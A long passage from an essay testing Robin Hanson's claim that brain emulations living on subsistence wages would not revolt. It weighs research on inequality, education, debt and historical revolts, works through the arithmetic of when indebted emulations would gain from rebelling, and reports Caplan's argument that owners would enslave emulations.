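Newer work is less favourable to Hanson. Radatz and Baten (2025), in *Measuring Multidimensional Inequality and Its Impact on Civil War Outbreak*, cover 193 countries from 1810 to 2010. Because old income records are patchy, they measure inequality using income, land ownership and differences in height, since better-fed groups grow taller. They find that the risk of civil war rises steadily with inequality, and argue that inequality is a cause. According to their university, the risk in the United States has risen from 10% to 21% as inequality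 has grown over the past thirty years.

A link between inequality and civil war doesn't show that the poor attacked the rich. In the decades before the American Civil War, the height gap between unskilled workers and people with higher incomes grew from 1.6 to 3.0 centimetres, which is consistent with such a link. But the leaders of the 1861 rebellion were slave owners defending their property.

Studies may conflict partly because they tested for a straight-line relationship when the real one is curved. Ustyuzhanin, Fain and Korotaev (2025), in *Impact of Economic Inequality on the Probability of Revolutionary Events*, studied most of the world's countries from 1995 to 2021. As wealth inequality rose, both armed and unarmed uprisings became more likely at first, then less likely. Income inequality showed the same pattern only for armed uprisings. They think the risk eventually falls because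 an elite that owns enough can suppress some opponents and buy off the rest. But greater inequality in access to education and health care raised the risk at every level.

If this curve applied to emulations, owners might be safer with nearly all the capital than with half of it. But that level of inequality is far outside the range of the countries in the sample, and the conclusion depends on the owners' guards staying loyal.

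*Inequality and social unrest in India* (Couttenier, Lucchetti and Vandewalle, 2026) used bank account records from 2,197 villages to study how inequality affects unrest. To separate this effect from other causes of unrest, it used unusually good water supplies, which benefit a village's highest earners most. A 10% rise in its measure of inequality raised the probability of unrest in a given village and month by 6.5%, for example from 1% to 1.065%. The poor need not have lost anything for unrest to rise. However, plentiful water might also affect unrest in other ways, such as by keeping farm workers busy, and unrest in a village is much less severe than a revolution.

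The evidence on poverty is clearer, at least for armed revolts. *Wealth and Rebellion* (Ustyuzhanin, 2024) finds that armed revolts become less common as average income rises. Poor people give up less by fighting, and poor states are bad at stopping them. Unarmed revolutions are most common in middle-income countries, where people have the education and contacts to organise but still expect to gain from a change of regime. *Economic development and revolutions* (Ustyuzhanin, Fain and Korotayev, 2026) finds the same middle-income peak using independent sources.

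Emulations would be hard to place on this curve. They would have very low incomes, like people who start civil wars, but the skills and communications of a rich country, like people who protest in city squares. A government or landlord could also switch them off, which would make either kind of revolt harder than it has been for anyone in the data.

### Who sympathises with revolt

*What makes a revolution?* (MacCulloch, 2001) used surveys of about a quarter of a million people to study who supported a revolt, which national figures do not show. After allowing for lasting differences between countries, it found more support where inequality was high and among people with low incomes. It predicted that reducing inequality by the difference between the United States and Luxembourg would cut support by 7.7 percentage points, and that losing $3,510 of income, in 1985 dollars, would raise it by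 the same amount. A later article, *Income Inequality and the Taste for Revolution* (MacCulloch, 2005), reported that a one-standard-deviation rise in inequality explained up to 38% of a standard deviation in support for revolt.

This is the best evidence on attitudes against Hanson's claim. MacCulloch concludes that governments can buy off would-be rebels by reducing inequality or by "going for growth". Growth would not buy off emulations while copying kept them at subsistence.

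People can resent inequality only if they notice it, and Gimpelson and Treisman show that people often misjudge how unequal their country is. In a 2009 survey, people in 40 countries saw five diagrams of a society, from a steep pyramid with most people at the bottom to shapes with most people in the middle or near the top, and chose the one that best described their own. Using incomes after taxes and benefits, Gimpelson and Treisman calculate that 29% chose correctly, compared with the 23% expected from random guessing. In Norway, 61% chose correctly, but in Ukraine, which was one of the most equal countries in the world, 63% chose the steep pyramid.

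Perceived poverty strongly predicted how much tension people reported between rich and poor, while actual poverty was only weakly related to it. The influence could run the other way, since people who already dislike the rich may overestimate how much the rich have. Reported tension is also much milder than revolt. Still, the finding weakens any forecast that infers workers' anger directly from the capital share, including calculations of what workers could win.

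When a million strangers guess at something, some of their errors may cancel out, but Gimpelson and Treisman point out that this doesn't happen when people share the same sources of information, because they make the same mistakes. A million copies of Alice with the same memories and the same news would be an extreme case. They might all underestimate what the owners have, or all believe a rumour that exaggerates it.

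Even people who see inequality growing may learn to accept it. *Failure to Respond to Rising Income Inequality* (Son Hing, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) argues that rising inequality can itself trigger psychological processes that stifle protest. This supports Hanson's view that poor societies come to tolerate things that would horrify people today.

### Who takes part

In *Poverty, Exclusion, and Dissent*, Desai, Olofsgård and Yousef (2008) tested whether people who say in surveys that they favour revolution also take political action. They used answers from about 44,000 people in some 40 low- and middle-income countries. One question asked whether society "must be radically changed by revolutionary action", and another whether political violence could be justified. They measured political activity by giving each person 1 point for having signed a petition, 2 for joining a boycott, 3 for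 a lawful demonstration, 4 for an unofficial strike and 5 for occupying a building.

People with political and economic grievances were more likely to want a revolution and to excuse violence, but less likely to take part in collective action. Upper-middle-income people dominated the protests, and Desai and colleagues think these protesters ultimately wanted to preserve the existing order. Income alone had no significant effect on support for revolution. This conflicts with MacCulloch's result, perhaps because the sample of countries was different.

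The measures are rough. Desai and colleagues counted people as aggrieved about inequality if they said incomes should be more equal, which records their opinion of what should happen rather than what they have observed. The five activities also don't include armed revolt, which someone who never signs petitions might still join.

The gap between anger and action would still be good news for owners if it carried over to emulations, but it might not. The aggrieved people in these surveys were often marginal in their societies, whereas the Alices are skilled workers at the centre of the economy, in constant contact with each other. Farzanegan and Gholipour's *Internet, inequality, and regime stability* covers more than 120 countries between 1996 and 2020. Higher inequality was associated with less instability where few people used the internet, and with more instability where many did. Every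 emulation would live on a network, but the owners might run it and could use it to watch for trouble.

Hope of getting ahead may also keep people from joining revolts. *Social Mobility and Political Instability* (Houle, 2019) compared more than 100 countries and found that riots, general strikes, guerrilla wars and revolutions were more likely where people had little chance of moving up or down in society. *New Study Shows Political Unrest Often Starts With Lack of Upward Mobility* (Tyrrell and Kim, 2017) reports that the unrest came from poor families who saw little hope of rising, and that Houle found no risk from rich families losing status. Tyrrell and Kim work for the conservative Heritage Foundation and use Houle's study to argue for free markets, a conclusion that goes beyond its findings.

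By this standard, a world of emulations looks dangerous, because Alice cannot afford to retrain. Her clan might still become better off if an investor retrained one Alice and copied her, but whether that gave today's Alices any hope would depend on how much they saw those copies as themselves.

Workers who are doing well may also worry about losing their position. Leventoğlu's *Social Mobility, Middle Class and Political Transitions* argues that the middle class must choose between autocracy, which redistributes less now, and democracy, which guarantees more redistribution later. A Bob who has just replaced an Alice faces a similar choice. Under redistribution, he would pay for her retirement today, but he will probably need the same help when somebody replaces him.

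### Who leads

The economist John Cochrane, whom Caplan quotes on Econlib, dismisses the idea that the poor will rise up and take the wealth if nobody redistributes it. "Inequality was pretty bad on Thomas Jefferson's farm," he writes, but Jefferson started a revolution and his slaves did not. Cochrane's claim that the poor have never overthrown the rich is too strong, since Haiti's slaves overthrew their owners, but he is right that many revolutionary leaders were well off. Hanson's figures on the prosperous American colonies support Cochrane's point better than Hanson's own, because they show that people do not need to be poor to start a revolution.

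Revolts may not always need leaders. *Vanishing Vanguard* (Ustyuzhanin, Zinkina and Korotayev, 2026) examined mass uprisings from 1791 to 2019 and found that leaderless uprisings do occur, but that the phenomenon is older and more modest than recent commentary suggests. A clan of copies might manage without a leader more easily than a human crowd, since its members could often guess each other's plans.

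If emulations did need leaders, the poorest would be unlikely to lead, because a worker who must earn 20 a day to stay alive cannot take a month off to organise. A rich emulation could, and Hanson expects there to be some. In Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Inequality*, he predicts that individual wealth will become more unequal, partly because very long lives give fortunes more time to diverge. He estimates that at the top of today's distribution, fortunes ten times as large are about 25 times as rare (a "tail power" of about 1.4), and he expects them to become only ten times as rare (a tail power of 1). Some of these very rich emulations might want to replace the existing owners, and could offer to cancel the workers' debts in return for support.

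### Concessions made from fear

Revolts may be rare because the poor pose little threat, or because elites notice the threat and pay to remove it. In the second case, the number of revolts is a poor measure of how much owners stand to lose.

Germany's chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, banned socialist organisations in 1878 and then introduced compulsory insurance against sickness in 1883, accidents in 1884, and disability and old age in 1889. He hoped that workers who expected a pension from the state would lose interest in socialism. The Social Democrats still won more votes than any other party in 1890, but Germany had no revolution until 1918, when it was losing a world war.

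*Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) looked across European countries between 1820 and 1938 for evidence that fear of revolution led rulers to extend the vote, which a single case could not show. Fear is hard to measure, so the paper used revolutions in other countries as a proxy, because they warned rulers and encouraged rebels at home. One more revolutionary event in a European country was associated with a two-percentage-point increase in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75% higher odds of a major suffrage reform. For a country with a 10% chance of reform, that would raise the chance to about 16%.

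In March 1848, street fighting broke out in Vienna and then in Berlin. On 21 March, two days after the clashes in Berlin ended, the Danish king offered a liberal constitution to the crowds outside his palace. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would experience two days as more than five years, so a biological owner who made concessions as quickly as the king did might be too late.

Countries that were ready for democracy might also have been more exposed to revolutions abroad for some unrelated reason. Aidt and Jensen estimate that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to explain away the main result. Later work supports this result. In *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues report that riots caused by drought made democratic change more likely in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and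 2007. They also estimate that Britain's reform-minded parties would not have won a majority in 1831 without the Swing Riots, a wave of unrest among rural workers. The economist Roger Congleton objects that European countries nearly always adopted liberal reforms through their existing constitutional rules, often without a large revolt beforehand, and that many big demonstrations achieved nothing obvious. His point about constitutional rules is weaker than the others, because a parliament that fears revolt can still follow its own rules.

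Elites can also respond to fear with force. In Aidt and Jensen's model, they prefer to share power if

cost of repression > yearly loss from sharing power / (1 − *β*),

where *β* is how much they value next year compared with this one. Suppose sharing power would cost each owner 1 a year, and *β* is 0.9. The loss is then worth 10 in total, so owners will give way only if putting down the threat would cost each of them more than 10.

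Owners with Hanson's repossession tracker could repress emulations very easily, so they would have little reason to share power with them. They might still make smaller concessions, such as a slow retirement, which would cost little and leave the owners in charge.

Some governments respond to protests with both force and spending. Ustyuzhanin describes how activists in Saudi Arabia called a "Day of Rage" for 11 March 2011, during the Arab Spring. One man turned up at the demonstration in the capital, and the police soon arrested him. Hundreds of people joined other protests over the following days. The government dispersed them and announced a large social programme, which included two months' extra salary for civil servants. It could afford to spend this much even though the revolt had barely started. Such spending may well help prevent conflict. In *Redistribution, income inequality, and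 conflict in developing countries*, Parsons and Rabhi studied 93 countries from 1990 to 2021 and found less internal conflict where governments redistributed more.

Hanson suggests that large concessions have a different cause, mass warfare. In *Em Redistribution*, on Overcoming Bias, he writes that big increases in top tax rates over the past two centuries mostly followed wars in which more than 2% of the population served. The top American rate rose from 15% to 67% in 1917. Once researchers allowed for such wars, increases had no correlation with a country's wealth, democracy or ruling party. He tentatively concludes that redistribution between emulations may depend on how often their cities fight large wars. Rulers who need millions of soldiers have to keep them willing. A city that could copy its whole army from a few loyal people would not need to, so its workers might get less.

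### With whom would emulations compare themselves?

Cochrane questions whether a vegetable picker in Fresno would know or care how many hedge fund managers in Connecticut own private jets. People mostly compare themselves with those they meet. Emulations might compare themselves with the owners, other clans or their own copies, and each comparison would lead to a different kind of conflict.

Hanson expects emulations to compare clans. He thinks each clan will deal with inequality among its own members, much as families do now, and that there will be little redistribution between cities or generations. Since most wages would be near subsistence, average incomes would differ less between clans than they do between families today, so he expects less demand to even them out. But within the fourfold range of wages he describes, a copy of Alice earning 20 a day could still envy a copy of Bob earning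 80.

Clans would be far more unequal in size. Hanson predicts that most emulations will be copies of a few hundred people. He doubts that anyone will try to correct this, because societies have almost never taken from families with many descendants to help those with few. But a clan, unlike a family today, could die out because a competitor learned a new programming language. A shrinking clan might see its size as a matter of survival, and it would blame the clan that replaced it as readily as the landlord. That anger could lead workers to fight each other and leave the owners' property alone.

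Comparisons between copies could be the most painful, because if one Alice retires in comfort while another faces eviction, neither can attribute the difference to talent or upbringing. How they react may depend on whether a clan is more like a person or a family, a question one of Hanson's readers raised on Overcoming Bias. If copies could merge their memories, they would all eventually remember one Alice's good luck as their own. Hanson assumes that they could share only the memories from before they split, which makes them more like siblings, who can be bitter rivals. An owner could exploit this rivalry by rewarding a few members of each clan, at the risk of showing the others exactly what he was refusing them.

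The comparison most likely to lead to expropriation is with the owners, and distance might discourage emulations from making it. Biological humans would live more slowly than emulations and outside their cities, and an Alice might think about them as rarely as the vegetable picker thinks about people in Connecticut. But she would know how much rent she paid, and any emulation could look up who received it.

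If emulations and humans belonged to the same welfare system, governments would officially compare their incomes. Hanson points out that a typical emulation would have less money than the poorest human, so a system that looked only at income would transfer money from humans to emulations. Governments could adjust for the fact that emulations need much less to live on, but then they might also press poor humans to become emulations to save money. Transfers based only on income would also, oddly, move money from the descendants of less successful humans to the largest clans, because most of the poorest emulations would be copies of the few people whom employers had found most worth copying.

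## Educated and indebted workers as likely rebels

Many leaders of past revolutions were educated people outside the ruling elite. A reader of Overcoming Bias raised this point against Hanson in the comments on "The Poor Don't Revolt", asking whether emulations would not be "the type of well-educated non-elites that love revolution". The reader also asked who would make an emulation without getting something back. If the makers want a return, emulations will start life as slaves or debtors, and either group could gain from a revolt even if they left everyone else's property alone.

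Other readers added to the objection. One reasoned that if emulations can become better educated by buying extra computing, almost all of them will have more education than their jobs require. Another pointed out that copies of the finest minds would not have lived in poverty before, and asked whether Hanson would expect a poor copy of himself not to revolt. A third thought that middle-class leaders cannot succeed without the anger of the poor. Human revolutions have often needed an alliance between the middle class and the poor, but the emulated programmers on Google's server farm would be both educated and poor.

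Hanson admitted in 1994 that few people who would make productive emulations were willing to work for subsistence wages, but he expected selection to favour those few.

Memories of a better life might be most dangerous among the first copies. In another discussion on Overcoming Bias, a reader suggested that revolutions happen when life has been improving and then suddenly gets worse. A newly copied lawyer would experience such a sudden drop, since she would remember owning a house and wake up owing money for her body. Later copies would mostly be made from emulations who were already working, so their most recent memories would be of ordinary days on a low wage. The house would also be a more distant memory, since an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 1,000 years in one calendar year.

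### What a debtor could win

Debt greatly changes the test of whether a revolt pays. In the earlier example the economy produces 100,000 a day, workers earn 70,000 of it, and fighting destroys a fifth of output. Workers who will lose everything if they are defeated need an 87.5% chance of victory. Now suppose they have to hand 30,000 of their wages to lenders. They keep 40,000, and a victory that cancels the debts and seizes the capital gives them 80,000. Their income doubles, and the chance of victory they need is

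40,000 / 80,000 = 50%.

Each additional 10,000 in repayments lowers that figure by 12.5 percentage points. Hanson's remark that rebels could take only a modest fraction of total wealth does not apply here, because owners and lenders together receive 60% of all income.

Debtors might stop paying instead of seizing anything. If they all did and the economy was undamaged, their income would rise from 40,000 to 70,000. For this to be worthwhile, they would need a 57% chance of success if they would lose everything by failing, but only a 12% chance if failure meant resuming payments with a tenth less income.

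The more a worker still owes, the more it has to gain from a revolt. The copy in the earlier example borrows 700 and repays 8 a day for 100 days, so it owes 800 on its first morning and 80 after 90 payments. If Google staggers the loans, many of its workers will have nearly paid off their bodies and won't want to risk losing them. If it makes a million Alices in one morning, they will all owe the full 800 at the same time, which is when they have the most to gain from revolting.

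### Where the human fortunes come from

In the 1994 scenario, the repayments that Hanson expected to make humans richer are also what the debtors could gain by revolting. If repayments rose from 30,000 to 40,000 a day, owners and lenders would receive 70,000 instead of 60,000, but the workers would need only a 37.5% chance of victory for revolt to be worthwhile.

The tension is smaller if most of each repayment covers costs. A lender who advances 700 and gets back 800 makes a profit of 100, and the other 700 replaces what the lender spent on the brain and body. If bodies wear out just as the loans end, 26,250 of the 30,000 repaid each day pays for new bodies, and humans can spend only 3,750. Workers who won a revolt would have to buy new bodies too, which would cut their 80,000 to 53,750. That is still a third more than they had before, but they would need a 74% chance of winning for a revolt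 to be worthwhile. Competition between lenders therefore gives workers less reason to fight over the debts, but it also removes most of the income that was supposed to make humans rich.

Rebels might not look that far ahead. If their bodies last another 100 days, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed can live on the full 80,000 for what feels to them like 274 years.

Hanson wanted emulations to lend as well as borrow. If copy clans held half the loans, and the clans that lent were the same ones that borrowed, the workers would get back 15,000 of the 30,000 they repaid. They would then have 55,000 a day without revolting, and would need a 69% chance of victory for a revolt to improve on that.

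### Graduates without good jobs

The best-known modern support for the readers' claim about education is the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010 and brought down three rulers within a year. Campante and Chor, in *Why was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?*, found that eight of the 20 countries where schooling had grown most since 1980 belonged to the Arab League. Egyptians aged 15 and over had an average of 2.6 years of schooling in 1980 and 7.1 in 2010. Tunisia, Egypt and Yemen had large gains in schooling but high unemployment, while Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had the schooling and jobs to match, and saw no mass protests. Many people wrongly believed that the Tunisian street vendor who set himself on fire at the start of the uprisings was a university graduate. Campante and Chor think the rumour spread because so many graduates were in his position.

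Campante and Chor (2011), in *The People Want the Fall of the Regime*, used nearly 200,000 survey responses from 84 countries to study which people protested, something comparisons between countries cannot show. They predicted each person's place on a ten-step income scale from schooling, age, occupation and other details, then measured how far the person's actual income fell below the prediction. Educated people whose incomes fell short were especially likely to demonstrate, boycott or occupy buildings. A shortfall of about two steps widened the gap in protest between university graduates and people who had not finished primary school by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The shortfall had no clear effect on whether people signed petitions, and a less consistent effect on whether they voted.

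Some of the causation may run the other way, since a person who spends a lot of time at demonstrations may earn less because of it. Campante and Chor reply that this would not easily explain why the link between low earnings and protest is stronger among the educated.

Campante and Chor offer two explanations for the pattern. Disappointed graduates are angry, and they also give up less income by protesting, because the job market pays so little for their time. Campante and Chor think anger alone would also have produced more petitions, so the small loss of income must matter. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because an angry person may think petitions are useless.

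The two explanations lead to different forecasts for emulations. A server farm full of lawyers on subsistence wages is dangerous if educated people rebel out of anger, but much less so if they rebel because they have spare time. An unemployed Egyptian graduate could live with his parents for years, whereas an emulation without work soon faces eviction.

Emulations may not even count as disappointed. The survey measure compares people's incomes with those of similar people, and nearly every emulation with Alice's training would earn what she earns. Her income would fall short only of what her original used to earn, or of what she thinks a programmer deserves.

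Elections may also give disappointed graduates a safer outlet. Outside the Middle East, Campante and Chor counted 19 countries with unusually high unemployment and unusually large gains in schooling, and 13 of them changed their leader between 2005 and 2009. Only two of the eight such countries in the Middle East did so, and one of those was Iraq, where the change followed a foreign occupation. On a ten-point scale of democracy, the Middle Eastern countries averaged 1.1 and the others 8.3. Owners who keep emulations from voting might therefore be taking away the emulations' easiest way to replace a government they dislike.

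The closest match to the Arab graduates may be biological humans. Stuttaford (2016), in *Robot Envy*, predicted that automation would push lawyers, doctors and financiers out of good jobs, and that they would supply a revolt with a large and effective "officer class". Emulations would take the same jobs much faster. A human lawyer who lost her income and owned no shares would have education, free time, probably a vote, and clear memories of a better life. She might do well in a human election, but her thinking would be roughly a thousand times too slow to lead the emulations.

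### The exam that disappeared

People whose ambitions are blocked may be more likely to rebel than the very poor. A commentary in Project Syndicate argues that extreme poverty makes people apathetic, and that the greater risk comes from those who have begun to rise and then can't go further. China provided an unusually good test in September 1905, when the government abolished the civil service exam it had used to recruit its elite for some 1,300 years. The ruling dynasty fell in the revolution that began six years later.

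Anyone who passed the entry-level exam joined the gentry, who paid no taxes and were exempt from corporal punishment. The government fixed the number of passes for each of 262 prefectures and almost never changed it, so candidates had much better odds in some places than in others. Bai and Jia (2015), in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, reasoned that people in places with better odds lost most when the exam ended. They traced the home prefectures of 1,277 members of revolutionary organisations between 1900 and 1906. After the abolition, a one-standard-deviation increase in passes per head raised the probability that people from a prefecture joined the revolutionaries by 7.7 percentage points, about half the average probability for the period. Prefectures with more passes per head were also more likely to have early uprisings in 1911.

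Bai and Jia found no sign that prefectures with many passes per head were already more rebellious. The trend there was no different before September 1905, and passes had no link to the Boxer Rebellion of 1899–1901, which had nothing to do with the exam. They also considered whether men who had already passed were defending their status, and whether people with a modern education were spreading new ideas. Study abroad was associated with revolution, but no more strongly after 1905 than before. The evidence best fits a revolt by people who had hoped to pass and now never would.

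Alice is in a similar position when a new programming language arrives. She has put her effort into a skill, and somebody else's decision makes it worthless overnight. Unlike her, China's disappointed candidates stayed alive and had six years to organise. But at 1,000 times human speed, six years take a little over two days, so a week's notice of eviction would give the Alices plenty of time.

Bai and Jia also found that abolishing the exam had a larger effect where people had stronger social ties, which help them act together. Few human communities have ties as close as those of a copy clan whose members have only recently separated.

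### Too many candidates for the elite

Turchin, who studies cycles of instability in history, has built a general theory on cases like these. He counts "elite overproduction" as one of three main causes of unrest, along with falling living standards for ordinary people and governments that run out of money. Elite overproduction occurs when a society has far more people qualified for high positions than it can place, which gives those who miss out a reason to turn against the system. In 2010 he forecast a period of instability in the United States and Western Europe, and he now calls the American part of that forecast a success.

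Minding the Campus' *Degrees of Discontent* (2026) recalls that many academics questioned Turchin's methods and that the New Statesman called his prophecies "empty". Mounk, in *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, accepts that a gap between graduates' expectations and their jobs destabilised India in the 1970s and Egypt in the 2000s, but denies that America has a surplus elite. He also notes that the idea is much older than Turchin's name for it. The political scientist Samuel Huntington had already written that "alienated university graduates prepare revolutions", while people with less schooling plan coups or cause smaller disturbances. One successful forecast of something as broad as instability is weak evidence for the theory, because it cannot separate the effect of surplus graduates from that of inequality or public debt.

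Even if Turchin is right about humans, few emulations would be likely to belong to a surplus elite. Suppose 100,000 able people have their brains scanned, and employers choose 1,000 of them to copy. The other 99,000 have good reason to feel cheated, but there is only one of each. The chosen 1,000 have billions of copies between them, so almost every emulation belongs to a clan that succeeded. But these copies earn only a subsistence wage, so they may not feel successful.

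### Would educated rebels be peaceful?

Education also seems to affect how people revolt. In *Education and Revolutions*, Medvedev, Ustyuzhanin and Korotayev (2021) sorted 370 revolutionary episodes between 1950 and 2019 by average schooling in the country. Where adults averaged less than 5.6 years of schooling, 26% of the episodes were mainly nonviolent. The share rose to 51% in the next group of countries and to 90% where adults averaged more than 12.3 years. In *Quantitative analysis of socio-demographic factors of revolutionary destabilization*, Korotayev links unarmed revolts with relatively high schooling and armed ones with poverty and low schooling. He also finds that inequality raises the risk of both.

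Educated countries are usually also rich, so it is hard to tell whether education or wealth keeps their revolts peaceful. After Medvedev and colleagues controlled for population, area, democracy and discrimination, each extra year of schooling raised the odds that a revolt would be nonviolent by about 24%. When they also controlled for average income, the figure fell to about 15% and was no longer statistically significant. This matters for emulations because they would have the schooling without the income.

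Only some of the reasons Medvedev and colleagues give for the pattern would apply to emulations. They suggest that schooling teaches tolerance, helps people organise, and gives them a good income that a war would put at risk. Emulations would keep their originals' tolerance and ability to organise, but they would have no good income to protect.

A peaceful revolt, such as a mass default, could still ruin the owners. Medvedev and colleagues cite research suggesting that nonviolent campaigns are more effective than violent ones, though harder to organize. Copy clans might organize them more easily than humans do.

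### What debtors have fought for

Three revolts show what people in debt have tried to win, and how much of it they got.

In Athens around 600 BC, poor farmers pledged their own bodies as security for loans. *The Constitution of the Athenians*, a history from Aristotle's school, says that lenders could enslave those who failed to pay, along with their children, and that the people eventually rose against the rich. After a long struggle, both sides agreed to let Solon settle the dispute. He cancelled the debts and banned loans secured on a person's body, and in his poems he boasts of bringing home Athenians whom creditors had sold abroad. The poor were disappointed that he refused to redistribute the land, and the rich resented losing their loans. The factions were soon fighting again, and a tyrant took power about 35 years later. The history was written more than 250 years after these events,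 and at least one ancient writer believed that Solon had only reduced the interest on the debts.

The Athenian case is the closest of the three to that of indebted emulations, who would also pledge their bodies as collateral for loans. The Athenian debtors gained their freedom and had their debts cancelled, but they did not gain the capital.

In Massachusetts in 1786, farmers faced lawsuits from creditors and heavy state taxes that they had to pay in scarce coin. Many had fought in the War of Independence, including Daniel Shays, the former captain who gave the rebellion its name. In August, about 1,500 men occupied the courthouse at Northampton to stop the judges from hearing debt cases, and crowds closed other courts that autumn. In January 1787, Shays led more than a thousand men to Springfield to try to seize the federal arsenal. The militia fired cannon at them, killing four and scattering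 the rest, and an army paid for largely by Boston merchants put down the revolt within weeks. That spring, voters voted out the governor. The new legislature cut taxes and gave debtors some relief, and Shays later received a pardon.

The rebels therefore lost the fighting but won part of what they wanted, because they and their sympathisers could vote. However, the historian Leonard Richards studied the men who took part and found that debt was a poor guide to who rebelled. He found that family ties and local leaders often mattered more, and a copy clan would have plenty of both.

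Cotton prices in western India boomed during the American Civil War and fell after it. Moneylenders became less willing to lend just as the British raised the tax on land. On 12 May 1875, farmers gathered in the market town of Supa, near Pune, demanded that the moneylenders hand over their account books and bonds, and burned the papers. The riots spread to about thirty villages. The crowds looted some shops and set fire to some houses, but they used little violence against people and often left a lender alone once he had given up his papers. Police and troops restored order, and in 1879 the government passed a law that let judges examine the history of a loan rather than rely on the bond alone, and that restricted imprisonment for debt.

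These rebels mostly wanted to stop lenders from collecting, and were less interested in taking the lenders' other property. Emulations would find it harder to stop collection. They could not destroy debt records that had copies in a dozen data centres, so they would have to control the courts or the machinery that repossesses bodies. Defeated farmers in Massachusetts could go home to their farms, but emulations would have nowhere to retreat to because the hardware they run on would be the lender's collateral.

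We cannot estimate how often debtors revolt from cases chosen because they did. Bonded labourers in many countries have worked off loans for generations without any large revolt, so debt gives people a reason to revolt without making a revolt likely.

### Workers with no time to protest

Hanson's defenders can answer that almost all emulations would have jobs, unlike idle graduates or ruined farmers, and that one who took a day off to demonstrate would not have enough for the rent. Employers could also choose people who are content with such a life.

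Full employment is a good reason to doubt that a street movement will grow because people have nothing else to do, but a weaker reason to doubt that an organised clan will revolt, because the clan can create members to organise the revolt. If each of a million Alices underpaid her debts by 0.01 a day, the clan would have 10,000 a day, enough to run 500 full-time organisers. Lenders would have trouble noticing such small shortfalls, but an auditor who added up the whole clan's accounts would see the total.

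Jobs would also give emulations access to systems that owners depend on. Unemployed graduates in Cairo could gather in a square to protest, but an employed emulation might be running the payments system, and could do more damage by sabotaging it than by refusing to work.

### Agreeing to a life in debt

The remaining reply is that the workers accepted their debts in advance, since each original agreed to the loan and the copy starts with the same values. Hanson likens people who would rather have many poorer copies than one richer self to parents who give up a life of leisure to have children.

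But agreeing to a loan and revolting against it involve different comparisons. Suppose the lawyer values her own life at 100, an indebted copy's life at 10, and never existing at 0. She agrees to the copy because 10 is more than 0. Once the copy exists, it compares its 10 with the 30 it might have if it stopped paying, and perhaps with the original's 100. It can be glad to be alive and still want the debt gone.

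The original also has little reason to bargain hard for her copies, because she keeps the job, the spouse and the possessions. She might negotiate better terms if she imagined that she could wake up as either the original or a copy. Her chance of waking up in debt would be one in two with a single copy, and 1,000 in 1,001 with 1,000 copies.

Unlike a child, who has no memory of making its parents' plans, the copy remembers reading the contract, agreeing to it and intending to keep it. A copy that takes promises seriously may feel bound by that memory. Another might feel that someone else made the promise and kept all the benefits. Lenders would prefer the first attitude and could look for it, but it might not last. Hanson expected that an emulation with a million copies would try even harder to be different from the rest, including in its values.

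Consent is least convincing when the person had no good alternative. Marinotti and Lubin (2021) discuss the television series *Upload*, in which a man accepts a company's terms of service while dying on a hospital trolley. His uploaded self then finds it has lost the right to own property or make contracts. Real cases might be similar. Hanson thought many early emulations could be cryonics patients, who arrange to be frozen at death in the hope of later revival. They would have given permission years before anyone could tell them what their copies would owe or earn.

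Human debtors had usually agreed to their loans too. The farmers of Massachusetts and western India borrowed in person, for their own benefit, yet some rebelled when coin became scarce or cotton prices fell. The lawyer's copy would face the same kind of shock if its wage fell after it agreed to the loan, unless the lender took a share of the wage instead of a fixed sum.

Lenders could also ask copies from time to time whether they still accepted the terms. Copies would answer honestly only if they could expect something better than eviction for saying no, such as a slow retirement.

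## 2014 to 2016: enslaved and docile emulations

Hanson's argument covers workers who own themselves, and he has never claimed that slaves would stay quiet. The argument is therefore less reassuring if few emulations would own themselves. Bostrom suggested in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that few might do so. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 18*, he thought digital workers might live much like slaves even if not literally enslaved, and that their makers might select workers who liked living that way.

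Hanson replied in the discussion under the guide that it was fanciful to imagine employers searching for people who would give them everything they had. He argued that workers near subsistence have almost nothing to give, and that "having a low wage is just not like being a slave". Another reader thought emulation makers would hardly need to search, because some people today care so little about what happens to a copy of themselves that they would accept almost any terms for it.

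A worker who enjoys serving has no grievance to act on. Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that making such a worker impairs its autonomy, which is a moral reason not to do it. But the worker may never resent this impairment, so it gives an owner no reason to expect a revolt.

### Caplan's argument for slavery

In a series of Econlib posts in June and July 2016, soon after Hanson published *The Age of Em*, Caplan wrote that he expected a large majority of emulations to be slaves in practice, with little human personality.

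His argument, as Caplan summarised it, is that people feel sympathy mainly for other humans, so most would not see an emulation as human, and their legal systems would not treat it as human either. In a later post, Caplan predicted that people would treat emulations worse than they treat other mammals, more like characters in a video game. A reader doubted that people would be so harsh to machines that could beg for their lives and contact their local government representatives.

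The people who make the first emulations decide whose brains to copy and what situation the copies wake up in. If neither law nor conscience stops them, they will do whatever is most profitable, and enslaving the copies will be one of their options.

Caplan thinks a selfish owner would then have only one reason not to treat workers as slaves: he does not know how much each of them can do. If he threatens to execute everyone who produces less than the top tenth, he will have to kill 90 out of every 100. If he sets a low quota, the most able workers can do less than they are capable of. Caplan uses this to explain why real slave owners often added rewards, such as cash or better treatment.

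An owner can find out how much an emulation called Alice is able to produce by running a few dozen copies of her, telling them their lives depend on the result, and measuring what they achieve. If each can write 30 programs a day, he demands 30 from every other copy and threatens terrible pain for writing 29. Because the copies can meet the quota, he rarely has to carry out the threat.

Caplan saw little reason to fear an organised rebellion because he expected owners to breed emulations for docility, as farmers do with livestock. Docile slaves are more profitable because the owner spends nothing on frightening them. Caplan noted that slave owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers", who made them obedient, and he thought copying the right brain would get the same result more quickly.

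Caplan called this a great outcome because he does not believe emulations would be conscious. But consciousness would not affect whether they revolt. If the original person would fight back under torture, the copy would too, whether or not it felt anything.

### Would slavery pay?

In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson answered that the rights to control a worker's pain, actions and income are separate, and that slave owners have combined them in different ways. On a galley or a cotton plantation, the owner dictated the work and enforced it with pain. Household slaves and those with complex jobs often decided many details themselves and kept some income, perhaps enough to eventually buy their freedom. Others chose their own jobs and homes and made regular payments to their owners, much like ordinary debtors. Some owners sold the rights back to the slave or the slave's associates, often on credit.

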